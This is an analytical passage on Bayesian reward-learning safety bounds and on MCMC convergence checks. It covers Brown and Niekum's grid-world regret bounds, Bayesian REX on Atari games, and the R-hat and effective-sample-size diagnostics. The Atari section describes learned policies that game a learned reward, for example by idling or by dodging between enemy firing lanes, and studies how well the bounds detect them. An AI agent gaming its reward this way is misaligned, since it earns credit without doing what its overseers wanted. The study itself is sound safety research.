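Brown and Niekum generated 200 grid worlds of 81 cells, randomly assigning each cell one of eight terrain types and drawing the true reward weights at random. The agent could move in four directions but slipped sideways 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators were optimal and provided trajectories of 100 steps, and the sampler assumed β = 100. They defined accuracy as the share of worlds in which the bound was at least as high as the true regret.

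One set of runs used policies from the Projection algorithm, an older learning method. The 0.95-VaR bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, with an average accuracy of 0.98. The 0.99-VaR bound averaged 1.14, 0.29 and 0.15 for the same numbers of demonstrations, with an average accuracy of 1.0. An older bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.59 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

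That comparison is weaker evidence for the new bound than it appears. The absolute weights sum to 1, so two cells can differ in reward by at most 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 no regret can exceed 10. The older bound was therefore uninformative after one demonstration and still uninformative after nine, when it was 47.53. It also gives a different kind of guarantee, which requires neither a Markov chain nor a posterior.

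Brown and Niekum's second baseline was harder to beat. It compares how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter each type of terrain and assumes that all the reward weight lies on the type with the largest difference. The VaR bounds were often four times tighter than this worst-case bound while remaining accurate.

Together, the high accuracy and falling bounds are evidence against gross failure. If the demonstrator model had been badly wrong, or if chains had regularly settled in the wrong region, the bounds should have fallen below the true regret more often. A chain that ignored the demonstrations and wandered over the prior could have produced high bounds and high accuracy, but its bounds would not have shrunk to 0.13. However, the test cannot separate errors in the demonstrator model from errors in sampling, and the two could partly cancel. It also cannot reveal the error from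 an approximating family, because the experiment did not use one.

The test also barely detects a shortage of effective draws. When the model is right, the true regret behaves like one more draw from the posterior, so its chance of being no higher than the k-th lowest of N independent draws is k/(N + 1). That chance is 96.4% for the 478th lowest of 495 draws and 96.1% for the 49th lowest of 50. Having too few draws makes some bounds too high and others too low, but these errors nearly cancel when averaged over many worlds. The drop from 96% to about 70% in the confidence of an individual bound would therefore have barely changed the measured accuracy.

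The overall chance of exceeding the bound is still about 4%, so the shortage can reasonably be ignored if someone fixes a policy in advance, computes one bound and reports it whatever it is. The shortage matters when a low bound triggers a decision, because the decision then selects the runs whose bound happened to come out too low.

To demonstrate policy improvement, Brown and Niekum started from the policy that was best under the most likely reward function. At each step they changed the action in whichever single state lowered the 0.99-VaR the most, and they stopped when no change helped. The resulting policy sensibly avoided a type of terrain that might have carried a large penalty. The binomial argument requires a policy chosen without looking at the draws. If the same draws guide the search and supply the final bound, the search can favor policies whose risks those draws happen to miss.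 Computing the final bound from a fresh chain would remove that bias, but not the bias from a region that both chains miss.

Another experiment used a simulated highway, a single demonstration of safe driving and three policies. The average 0.95-VaR bounds over 20 repetitions were 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. The worst-case baseline ranked the safe policy last. The ranking by VaR bound shows that the sampled rewards captured something about collisions. It doesn't show whether the bounds were high enough, because the task had no true reward function to compare them with. An error that halved all three bounds would have left the ranking unchanged.

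### Misjudged demonstrators

The bounds often failed when demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time and the sampler assumed β = 50. That value is within the range Brown and Niekum report from earlier work, which used 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations.

For example, suppose one of four actions is best and the other three have Q-values 0.1 lower. A demonstrator who chooses at random on 20% of steps will pick a worse action on 15% of steps. A model with β = 50 predicts errors on only 2% of steps. It can fit the extra errors only if the posterior shifts towards reward functions under which they were good choices, so the posterior becomes narrow and settles in the wrong place. A model with β = 10 predicts errors on 52% of steps, which is also wrong, but the posterior stays wide and the bound stays high. Underestimating a demonstrator's reliability is therefore usually safer than overestimating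 it.

Brown and Niekum may have made the problem worse by removing duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations. They did this because the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that appeared much more often than others. If a demonstrator chose the best action nine times in some state and a worse one once, the sampler received one record of each, without the frequencies that would have shown that the worse action was a mistake.

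Only the assumed β changed between the accurate and inaccurate settings, so this experiment reveals the first source of error, a wrong model of the demonstrator. It does not isolate that source perfectly, because a larger β also makes the posterior more sharply peaked, which can slow the chain's convergence. Ruling this out would have required a second chain or a longer run.

Later experiments often leave this error out by design. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar criterion, a limit on the posterior probability that regret exceeds a tolerance. It assumes that the learner knows β, and its simulated experts follow the same Boltzmann model. In a 10 × 10 grid, its method reached zero true regret within 50 queries, and by then the posterior probability of a regret of 0.1 or more was at most 10%. The experiments kept every other sample,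 leaving 100, 250 or 500 draws depending on the environment, and the paper reports neither R-hat nor an effective sample size. A hundred independent draws would be enough for a 0.95-VaR bound, but it would be the second-largest sampled value.

### Deliberately bad policies

In another 200 worlds, Brown and Niekum started with the optimal policy under the true reward and replaced its action with a non-optimal one in 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 randomly chosen states. The demonstrations were optimal and β was 100. After one demonstration, accuracy fell as the policies got worse for every bound except the 0.99-VaR bound. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95%, even for policies that were wrong in 64 of the 81 states.

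Even a perfect sampler could have produced the failures after one demonstration. The experimenters used the true reward to decide which actions were bad, so the policy contained information about the true reward that the posterior lacked, and that information always implied higher regret. A posterior quantile is not designed to bound regret for a policy chosen this way. After one demonstration, the bad actions would have been harmless under many of the sampled reward functions, but after nine they were bad under most of them.

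The experiment cannot separate the effects of poor convergence or too few draws from those of an adversarial choice of policy. Comparing the bounds with those from much longer chains would have helped, since any gap that remained with the longer chains could not have come from sampling error. In practice, the bound is more trustworthy for a policy learned from the same demonstrations than for one selected for being bad in ways the demonstrations do not cover.

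### Deciding when to stop

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) used the bound to decide where a robot should ask for demonstrations. The robot computes the VaR of its regret from each possible starting state, asks for a demonstration from the state where it is highest, and stops once the highest value falls below a threshold. In a simulated table-setting task, the robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon. Averaged over 100 trials, the 0.95-VaR of the placement error stayed above the actual worst error over 200 test layouts, but this average can hide individual trials in which the bound was too low.

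Regret in raw reward units makes a poor threshold because its scale is arbitrary. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggest dividing regret by the value of the optimal policy, which gives no sensible percentage if that value is zero or negative. Trinh and colleagues divide instead by the gap between the optimal policy and one that acts at random:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{random}}}$$

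An optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The robot reruns the sampler after each demonstration and stops when the 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR is at or below a threshold, such as 0.3.

The stated 95% confidence applies to a single check, not to the whole procedure, and repeated checks raise the risk that sampling error will make the robot stop too early. Suppose the true VaR stays just above the threshold for ten checks, each with a new chain of 495 independent draws. The 479th value falls too low 3.8% of the time, so the robot has a 32% chance of stopping too early at least once. With an effective sample size of 50, that chance exceeds 95%. These figures are close to the worst case, because the bound would rarely fall below the threshold if the VaR were far above it. Stopping too early also does little damage when the VaR is only just too high.

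Trinh and colleagues first tested the bounds in 5 × 5 grid worlds with four terrain types. The bounds were accurate in almost all of them and came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. They then tested the stopping rule in four environments: a grid world, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task of moving towards a goal while avoiding lava. They compared the rule with two baselines, one that stopped when the robot's policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations and one that stopped when the policy matched a held-out set of demonstrations.

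In the grid world and the driving task, the VaR rule had F1 scores near 1.00 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The F1 score rises with correct decisions to stop and falls with stopping too early or continuing unnecessarily. Across the experiments, the VaR rule scored significantly higher than the rule that waited for a stable policy, but not significantly higher than the held-out rule. Letting the robot choose where to ask for demonstrations reduced the number it needed by about 13%.

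F1 is a lenient measure for a safety rule because it weights stopping too early and continuing unnecessarily equally. If a robot stopped correctly 95 times, stopped too early 5 times and never continued unnecessarily, its F1 score would be 0.97. The score also doesn't penalize bounds that were too low if the true regret was still below the threshold. It can detect a demonstrator model or a chain that is wrong enough to change decisions, but not smaller errors in the tail.

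The same leniency helps explain why the rule was less affected by noise than Brown and Niekum's bound was at β = 50. A bound can fall below the true regret without causing a wrong decision if both are under the threshold. When Trinh and colleagues made some demonstrations suboptimal, the rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of them were suboptimal.

In the user study, 11 participants taught a simulated agent in the grid world and the driving task, with a threshold of 0.3. In the grid world, the VaR rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states, compared with 45% for the stable-policy rule and 64% for the held-out rule. In the driving task, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%, respectively. Participants rated the learned policies from 1 to 5. The VaR rule had the highest average ratings, 4.31 and 4.15, but the differences were not statistically significant. On average,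 14% of demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal.

Of these experiments, the user study comes closest to testing the model of the demonstrator, because real people do not make mistakes according to a formula. However, it mainly measured ratings and numbers of demonstrations, and a person may give a 4 to a policy with a rare but serious flaw. The sample was also too small to assess a 5% tail with much precision. Even if all 11 policies in one environment had met the threshold, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

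## Detecting reward hacking in Atari games from 200,000 sampling steps

Solving a planning problem for every reward function the chain proposes is feasible in a grid world but takes far too long in a video game. Brown and colleagues estimated that a single draw by standard Bayesian IRL in an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training. Their 2020 method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), produces 100,000 draws in about five minutes on a laptop. They used the draws to look for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the person wanted. Using the resulting lower bounds on return, they detected a reward-hacking policy in some games and missed it in others. The published results don't include a convergence check, so they don't show how much of the error came from the sampler.

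### From pixels to a single multiplication

The method starts with 12 recorded games by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. The learner receives the 66 pairwise preferences from this ranking but not the scores.

A neural network first learns to compress each observation (four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels) into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). It trains on the same 12 games, with tasks such as reconstructing the image, predicting the agent's action between two frames and predicting which of two games ranks higher. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and write the reward as a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = wᵀφ(s). Only the 64 weights in w remain uncertain. The total reward along a trajectory τ is

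$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w^{\top}\phi(s) = w^{\top}\Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau}\phi(s)$$

The computer calculates Φ_τ once for each recorded game. The Bradley-Terry likelihood, here with β = 1, depends only on each game's total reward, w·Φ_τ, so evaluating a new w takes little more than 12 × 64 multiplications.

The same shortcut works for a policy under test. Let Φ_π be the average of Φ_τ over 100 games played by the policy, and let W be a matrix with one sampled w in each row. The product WΦ_π lists the policy's expected return under every sampled reward function. Brown and colleagues report the 5th percentile of these returns, the 0.05-VaR, as the lower bound. Unlike the grid-world bound, it includes no margin for the limited number of draws. It also covers only uncertainty about w, and no choice of weights can represent something the person cares about if the 64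 features omit it.

### A random walk on a sphere

The sampler keeps the 64-dimensional weight vector w at length 1 to fix the scale of the rewards. A single chain starts at a random point. Each step adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, then rescales w to length 1. Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, which left 9,750 draws. For the game Seaquest, they raised the step size to 0.05.

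The paper reports no effective sample size, but it can be calculated for the simple case where every point on the sphere is equally probable, so that the chain accepts every proposal.

1. Rescaling cancels the noise along w itself. The noise in the other 63 directions moves the chain sideways by about 0.005 × √63, or 0.04.
2. A small sideways move of length d turns w by an angle whose cosine is about 1 − d²/2. The average cosine after one step is therefore 1 − 63 × 0.005²/2 = 0.9992125.
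3. The turns are independent, so the average cosine after k steps is 0.9992125 to the power k. A policy's return is a linear function of w, so this is also the autocorrelation of the return at lag k.
4. The autocorrelation time is (1 + 0.9992125)/(1 − 0.9992125), or about 2,540 steps. Dividing the 195,000 steps after burn-in by 2,540 gives 77.

The 9,750 retained draws would estimate a mean return about as precisely as 77 independent draws. For the 0.05-VaR, they would be equivalent to about 170 independent draws if the returns were roughly normal, because the chain moves in and out of the tail faster than it crosses the whole distribution. With 170 effective draws, the value reported as the 5th percentile could easily be the true 2nd or 8th percentile. The burn-in would be long enough, since the correlation with the starting point falls to 2% after 5,000 steps.

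A real posterior is narrower than the whole sphere, which shortens the distance the chain has to travel. It also makes the chain reject proposals, and each rejection wastes a step. For a small step size σ, a posterior standard deviation s and an acceptance rate a, the two effects combine roughly as

$$\tau \approx \frac{4}{a}\left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

On the full sphere, the spread s is 0.125 and the acceptance rate a is 1, so τ is 2,500 steps. If s were 0.05 in every direction and a were 0.5, τ would be 800 and the effective sample size about 240. The worst case is a posterior that is very narrow in a few directions and broad in the rest, because the narrow directions cause rejections and the chain still has to travel far in the broad ones. With s at 0.125 and a at 0.1, the effective sample size would be about eight.

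Twelve ranked games could well produce such a posterior. The likelihood depends only on the differences between 12 returns, so it constrains at most 11 directions. The prior constrains one more by requiring the lowest-ranked game to have a return of at least zero. In the remaining 52 dimensions, only the fixed length of w limits the weights.

The acceptance rate would help settle which case applies, but Brown and colleagues do not report it. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) describes tuning the step size of a related sampler until it accepted about 40% of proposals. In Seaquest, the larger step would raise the value of the retained draws to about 6,000 on a uniform sphere, but larger steps also cause more rejections when the posterior is narrow.

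### The policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the bounds rose from 7.9 for A to 31.5 for D as average scores rose from 481 to 2,587. Longer games also had higher predicted returns, which suggested that an agent might collect learned reward simply by staying alive. The researchers therefore added a policy that never acts. It scores nothing in Beam Rider but survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps.

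The do-nothing policy had the highest predicted mean return of the five, 102.5, but by far the lowest 0.05-VaR, −1,557.1. The ranked games contained little evidence about the reward for an idle screen, and a hundred thousand steps magnify that uncertainty. The low bound revealed the problem with this useless policy, which someone looking only at the mean would have chosen.

This detection would hold even with few effective draws. If the returns were roughly normal, the two figures would imply a standard deviation of about 1,000. With the effective sample sizes from the uniform sphere, the standard error would be about 115 for the mean and 160 for the 0.05-VaR. The mean could then easily be negative, but the bound would still be far below policy A's. The result could be reversed only if the chain never visited a large region where idling earns a high reward.

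Another test used a reward hack that an earlier version of the method had learned on its own. The agent moved left and right to stay between two of the enemies' firing lanes. Over 2,000 steps, it scored 2.2 and had a bound of 10.2, while a policy trained on the true score scored 2,135 and had a bound of 19.5. But a policy trained on Bayesian REX's most probable reward function had the highest bound, 38.1, and scored only 649.

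The results for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, are less clear. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball and scores 0. Its bound of 1.0 was lower than those of policies B to D (3.7 to 6.2) but higher than that of policy A (0.5), which scores 1.9. The policy trained on the most probable reward function had by far the best score, 401, but the worst bound, −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings could not rule out that hitting the upper bricks is bad, because this policy was too unlike the recorded games, the best of which scored only 32.

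The do-nothing policy's place in this ranking also depends on how long it runs. In Breakout it ran for 7,000 steps. The screen hardly changes before the ball is launched, so Φ_π and the bound should both grow almost in proportion to the number of steps. Over the 99,994 steps used in Beam Rider, the bound would be about 14, higher than for any of policies A to D.

Brown and colleagues corrected the Breakout result by adding two games to the ranking, one by the high-scoring policy as the best and one by the do-nothing policy as the worst. After they reran the sampler, the bound was 289.1 for the high-scoring policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy. Adding rankings takes little effort, but someone first has to notice which policies have misleading bounds.

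Seaquest, a submarine game, produced the most serious failure. The do-nothing policy again scored 0 but had a bound of 842.5, while policy D scored 888 and had a bound of 25.3. Anyone who chose the policy with the highest bound would have deployed the one that does nothing. Adding one ranked excerpt of idle play lowered the do-nothing policy's bound to −578.2.

### Ensembles and dropout

The appendix to the 2020 paper compares Bayesian REX with two other ways to estimate uncertainty, neither of which runs a Markov chain. One is an ensemble of five reward networks, which start from different random weights and train on different excerpts of the ranked games. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and then makes 50 versions of it by randomly switching off weights in its last layer.

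The table gives the 0.05-VaR of the do-nothing policy, followed in brackets by the lowest value among policies A to D. A method detects the hack if the first number is below the second. The three methods use different scales, so values can be compared only within a cell.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557.1 (7.9) | −5,643.7 (−304.0) | −3,385.7 (−1.5) |
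| Breakout | 1.0 (0.5) | −95,987.2 (−2,140.0) | 3,912.4 (5.2) |
| Enduro | −31.7 (48.2) | −3,875.9 (−157.4) | 849.8 (398.0) |
| Seaquest | 842.5 (10.8) | −28,209.7 (−889.3) | 10,478.5 (49.5) |
| Space Invaders | 3.8 (20.6) | −311.9 (−136.8) | −8.6 (0.8) |

By this test, the ensemble detected the do-nothing policy in all five games, Bayesian REX in three and dropout in two. The ensemble was much worse at ranking policies that play the game. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, its bound for policy D was well below its bound for the weaker policy A. Five networks are also too few to estimate a 5% tail, because a single network with low predictions can supply all of the lowest returns. The ensemble's success is therefore weak evidence that its bounds are accurate, but it shows that detecting this hack did not require a long Markov chain.

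### Data, features or sampler

The failure in Seaquest has three possible explanations. The 12 ranked games may have contained too little evidence against idling, the features may have been unable to distinguish idling from good play, or the chain may have missed reward functions that penalise idling.

The repair makes the second explanation unlikely. Brown and colleagues added a ranking and reran the sampler on the same frozen features, and the new draws penalised idling heavily, so suitable weights existed. Either the original posterior gave them less than 5% probability, in which case the data were at fault, or it gave them more and the chain failed to reach them. We cannot tell which from the repair, because it changed the posterior and started a new chain at the same time. It may also have changed the prior, since a prior that keeps the return of the lowest-ranked game at zero or above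 should have prevented a negative return for idling once an idle game ranked last.

Running several chains on the original 12 games would have been more informative, especially if some had started from the weights found after the repair. The likely cause would be the data if those chains had drifted back to reward functions that favour idling, and the sampler if they had stayed where they started. At the reported speed, four chains of 200,000 steps would take about 40 minutes.

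The only published diagnostic comes from a preliminary version of the method. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) plotted the paths of three randomly chosen weights out of 65 in Breakout and wrote that they "appear to be rapidly mixing". Three weights in one game are little evidence about the tail of a policy's return, and the plots do not carry over to the 2020 sampler, which scales the weights differently. In the earlier version, the absolute values of the weights summed to 1, so their average was about 0.015. The 2020 sampler keeps the weights on the unit sphere, where that average is typically about 0.1, but it uses the same step size of 0.005. The chain therefore needs roughly 40 times as many steps to cross a similarly broad posterior.

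The Breakout results also differ between the two versions. In 2019 the bound was −134.9 for the do-nothing policy and 75.7 for the policy trained on the most probable reward function, which is the correct order. In 2020 the order was reversed. The features, the scaling, the number of steps and the length of the idle game all changed between versions, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. For some of the other games, Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings.

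Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only assuming good features, accurate preferences and "rapid MCMC mixing". Brown repeats this caveat and proposes further work on the features, including ways to detect a missing one, but does not propose a test of mixing. A later public reimplementation by the GitHub user xqz-u, *A Study on Risk Evaluation in Imitation Learning*, includes instructions but no results or convergence checks. Its instructions are to sample with different games from those that trained the features. Brown and colleagues used the same 12 games for both, which can make the posterior too confident. The reimplementation also saves the whole chain to a file, so anyone who runs it can calculate the missing convergence diagnostics.

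## What R-hat and effective sample size detect in the tail

If Brown and colleagues had run several chains, they could have tested their Atari bounds with R-hat, the standard measure of whether chains agree. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992, and it has changed a good deal since. Aki Vehtari and four colleagues revised it in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, circulated in 2019 and published in 2021, because the older version passed some sets of chains that plainly disagreed, including chains that disagreed only in the tail. Their revision is now part of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics.

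### How R-hat compares chains

Suppose M chains each record N values of a quantity θ, such as the regret of a policy. Write θ̄ₘ for the average of chain m, θ̄ for the average of all the values, and sₘ² for the variance within chain m. The between-chain variance B and the within-chain variance W are

$$B = \frac{N}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar\theta_m-\bar\theta)^2, \qquad W = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m^2$$

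and R-hat is

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}$$

If all the chains sample from the same distribution, their averages come together as the chains get longer, and R-hat approaches 1.

Two long chains can each have a variance of 1 and look settled on their own, even though one is stuck around 0 and the other around 3. Their overall average is 1.5, so B/N is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. With W = 1, this disagreement raises R-hat to √5.5, or about 2.35.

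### Three failures and their repairs

Vehtari and colleagues built artificial chains with known faults and calculated R-hat for them. In one test, all the chains drifted in the same direction at the same rate. Their averages agreed, so the classical R-hat missed the drift. The repair is to cut each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, because a drifting chain has different averages in its two halves. (In the example above, splitting gives four half-chains, at 0, 0, 3 and 3, and lowers R-hat from 2.35 to 2.0, which is still far from 1.)

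Splitting doesn't help when chains differ only in spread, because R-hat compares averages. In another test, one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never explored the tails. Over 1,000 repetitions, split R-hat was always well under 1.1, the usual limit at the time. Folding fixes this by replacing each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws. A chain that stays near the middle has smaller distances on average, which R-hat can detect.

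The remaining failure involves very heavy tails. The variance of a Cauchy distribution is infinite, and in samples from it a few enormous values dominate W. When the researchers shifted one of four Cauchy chains two units to the right, R-hat stayed very close to 1. They therefore rank all S draws from all the chains together and replace the draw of rank r by

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r-3/8}{S-1/4}\right)$$

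where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The largest draw then counts only as the largest, however large it is. The revised R-hat applies this step to both the original and the folded draws of the split chains, and reports the higher of the two results.

These repairs have limits when θ is regret. If a policy is optimal under more than half of the sampled reward functions, the median regret is zero, and folding changes nothing. Ranking also discards the size of the regrets, so R-hat is the same whether the highest regret is 2.6 or 26. That matters little for VaR, but CVaR averages the worst regrets, so it needs its own estimate of simulation error.

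### Effective sample size in the bulk and in the tail

Chains can agree and still contain too little information. Bulk effective sample size (ESS) applies the usual ESS formula to the rank-normalised draws, and mainly measures how well the chains sample the centre of the distribution. It treats disagreement between chains as extra correlation, so if each chain is stuck in a different mode, bulk ESS is close to the number of modes found. Adding up a separate ESS for each chain could instead give thousands.

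Tail ESS is the smaller of two effective sample sizes (ESS), one for the 5% quantile and one for the 95% quantile. Each is computed from an indicator of whether a draw falls at or below that quantile. When Vehtari and colleagues sampled 50 independent Cauchy variables, the lowest tail ESS was 34 out of 4,000 draws.

For a safety bound, it is better to report the effective sample sizes (ESS) at the 5% and 95% quantiles separately, because a 0.95-VaR of regret depends on the upper quantile and a 0.05-VaR of return depends on the lower one. If more than 5% of regrets are exactly zero, the ESS at the lower quantile of regret only describes how often the chain moves between zero and positive regret.

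The same indicator gives the Monte Carlo error of the α-quantile. The procedure for a 90% interval is:

1. Calculate the effective sample size S_eff of the indicator.
2. Find the 5% and 95% quantiles, a and b, of the distribution Beta(S_eff·α + 1, S_eff·(1 − α) + 1).
3. Sort the S draws and read off the values at positions S·a and S·b.

For example, suppose 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of 400 at the 0.95 quantile. Then a is about 0.928 and b about 0.965, so the interval runs from roughly the 3,713th to the 3,859th value. The plain estimate is the 3,800th. Someone who reports the upper end gets a margin like Brown and Niekum's, without having to assume independent draws. The procedure also avoids estimating the density f at the quantile. (The paper's separate formula for the variance divides by f, but it should divide by f².)

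### Why the thresholds are 1.01 and 400

Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample sizes exceed 400. The older limit of 1.1 rested on an assumption by Gelman and Rubin that the variation between chains would shrink steadily as they ran. In practice, the early part of a run can pull all the chains towards the centre before they spread out again, so R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before convergence. The researchers found that this happens much more rarely with a limit of 1.01. Their simulations with four chains show how much more the stricter limit detects:

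| Fault | Detected at 1.1 | Detected at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Same drift in all chains | Drift accounts for 30% of the variance | Drift accounts for 2% |
| One chain shifted | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of a third of a standard deviation |
| One chain too narrow | Less than a quarter of the others' standard deviation | Less than three quarters |

They also sampled a standard test problem about the effects of coaching in eight schools. Four chains of 1,000 steps gave an R-hat of 1.08 for the hardest parameter, which passes the old rule, but the tail ESS was only 53. With 10,000 steps, R-hat was 1.01 and the tail ESS was 1,027. The old rule is still in use, and *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) gives 1.1 as its example of a common criterion.

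The ESS threshold of 400 is meant to make the diagnostics themselves reliable. Estimates of variance and autocorrelation are unreliable unless each half-chain has an ESS of about 50, which adds up to 400 across the eight halves of four chains. A bound may need a higher ESS. Bayesian REX's single chain was too short to meet the threshold even in the simplest case from the previous section, where its draws were worth about 170 independent ones for the 0.05-VaR. Brown and Niekum's 495 retained draws could have met it only if thinning had removed nearly all the correlation between them.

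Thinning can also hide poor exploration. Vehtari and colleagues ran the schools problem with a different sampler for 400,000 steps per chain, dropped the first half and kept every 200th step. All four chains failed in the same way to explore a narrow region, and the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from a reliable one. R-hat and ESS missed this because thinning had removed the stretches of repeated values where the chains got stuck. Brown and Niekum's sampler and Bayesian REX kept only every 20th step, so anyone who repeats those experiments should calculate the diagnostics before thinning.

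### Checking regret as well as reward weights

R-hat applies to one number at a time, so the analyst has to choose which numbers to check. *Nested $\hat{R}$* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) repeats the usual advice to calculate R-hat for every parameter but the Monte Carlo error only for the quantities of interest. Following this advice with reward functions can raise false alarms.

In a world with two states, A and B, the regret of a policy that stays in A is the amount by which B's reward exceeds A's, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose one chain samples rewards around 0 for A and 1 for B, and another samples rewards around 3 and 4, each with a variance of 1. R-hat for either state's reward is 2.35. But if the difference between the two rewards has the same distribution in both chains, so does the regret, and its R-hat is 1. The chains differ only by a constant added to every reward,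 which affects neither the Boltzmann likelihood nor the regret.

One remedy is to remove such differences before comparing the chains. *Endogeneity-Aware Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Multidomain Ordinal Assessments* (2026) does this for a statistical model whose hidden attributes have interchangeable labels, so attribute 1 in one chain may be attribute 2 in another. Before calculating R-hat, the researchers matched the labels across chains using the true structure, which they knew because they had simulated the data. For rewards, subtracting A's reward from every state's reward would remove the constant without knowing the true rewards.

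R-hat and effective sample size can also miss a real difference between chains, which is the more dangerous error. In *$R^*$*, Lambert and Vehtari (2020) drew 2,000 independent pairs of numbers for each of four chains. Every number came from a standard normal distribution, but the two numbers in a pair were uncorrelated in three chains and had a correlation of 0.9 in the fourth. R-hat was still below 1.001 for both numbers, and both effective sample sizes were above 7,000.

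If those numbers were the rewards of A and B, a regret bound would depend heavily on which chain it was computed from. The difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of 1.41 in the first three chains and 0.45 in the fourth, so the 0.95-VaR of regret is 2.33 in the first three and 0.74 in the fourth. R-hat calculated on the regret itself is about 1.013, which is above the 1.01 limit but below the old one.

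Regret therefore needs its own convergence check for each policy, because a difference between chains that doesn't affect one policy's regret may affect another's. The reward weights are also worth checking. If the chains disagree on the weights but agree on regret, further analysis must determine whether they found equivalent reward functions or different ones that happen to give this policy the same regret.

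### Bounds at the 99% level

Brown and Niekum also reported 0.99-VaR bounds, which tail ESS does not cover. A chain may move in and out of the top 5% of regrets often but enter the top 1% rarely, so the ESS can be much lower at the 99% quantile. Also, of 400 effective draws, only four lie beyond the 99% quantile, compared with 20 beyond the 95% quantile. The procedure above then gives a 90% interval of 0.5% to 2.3% for the chance of exceeding the supposed 99% bound. Having 20 draws beyond the 99% quantile would take an ESS of 2,000.

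Disagreement between chains can also remain hidden at the 95% quantile. Suppose four chains each supply 1,000 nearly independent draws. The fourth includes 35 draws, spread evenly over its run, from a region where regret is higher than anywhere else, and the other three chains never find this region. The 35 draws make up less than 1% of the pooled sample, so the 0.99-VaR falls just below the region's regrets. If the fourth chain is right, the region contains 3.5% of the posterior and the bound is too low. Ignoring random noise, split R-hat would be:

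| Quantity | R-hat |
|---|---|
| Regret, rank-normalised | 1.001 |
| Whether regret is at or below the 95% quantile | 1.003 |
| Whether regret is at or below the 99% quantile | 1.013 |

Only the check at the level of the bound fails. *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of check. Its local R-hat uses the indicator at any chosen quantile, and its R-hat-infinity is the highest local R-hat over all quantiles. Applied to regret, R-hat-infinity would detect the disagreement in this example without anyone having to guess at which quantile it occurs.

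### One long chain or several

Some statisticians prefer to run one long chain rather than several shorter ones with the same total number of steps. Each chain's early samples depend on its starting point and have to be discarded, so the total burn-in grows with the number of chains. With Bayesian REX's burn-in of 5,000 steps, one chain of 200,000 steps discards 2.5% of the total, and four chains of 50,000 discard 10%. Vehtari and colleagues reply that most computers can run chains in parallel, so the extra chains take no extra time.

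A different objection is that R-hat adds nothing to the ESS. Margossian and colleagues describe a proposal by Vats and Knudson to treat R-hat as another way of writing the effective sample size. For chains that have converged, R-hat is roughly

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\text{ESS}_{(1)}}}$$

where ESS₍₁₎ is the effective sample size of a single chain. An R-hat of 1.01 then corresponds to an ESS of about 50 per chain, which one long chain could establish by itself. Margossian and colleagues answer that this reading says little about whether the chains have converged in the first place. Vehtari and colleagues accept that a single chain would be enough if we could be certain that it had converged. As we usually can't, they accept a slightly noisier estimate in return for a more sensitive test.

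Four short chains are as likely as one long chain of the same total length to show a move between distant regions. Suppose a chain crosses from one region to another at random, on average once every 100,000 steps. A chain of 200,000 steps has an 86% chance of crossing at least once, and so do four chains of 50,000 steps between them if they all start in the same region. If the four start in different regions, they reveal the poor mixing even if none of them crosses. They don't correct it, because each has only a 39% chance of crossing. The share of draws in each region therefore mostly reflects where the chains started, and a quantile computed from the pooled draws would be meaningless.

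The case for running several chains is stronger for a safety bound, because an undetected failure to converge can make an unsafe policy look safe and the extra burn-in takes only some computing time. If the chains disagree, the next step is to run them longer or find a better sampler.

### Telling chains apart with a classifier

Lambert and Vehtari proposed a diagnostic called R* that compares all the parameters at once. If chains have mixed, nobody should be able to tell from a draw which chain it came from. They train a classifier on 70% of the draws to guess the chain, then test it on the rest. R* is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of random guessing. With four chains, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% would give an R* of 2.

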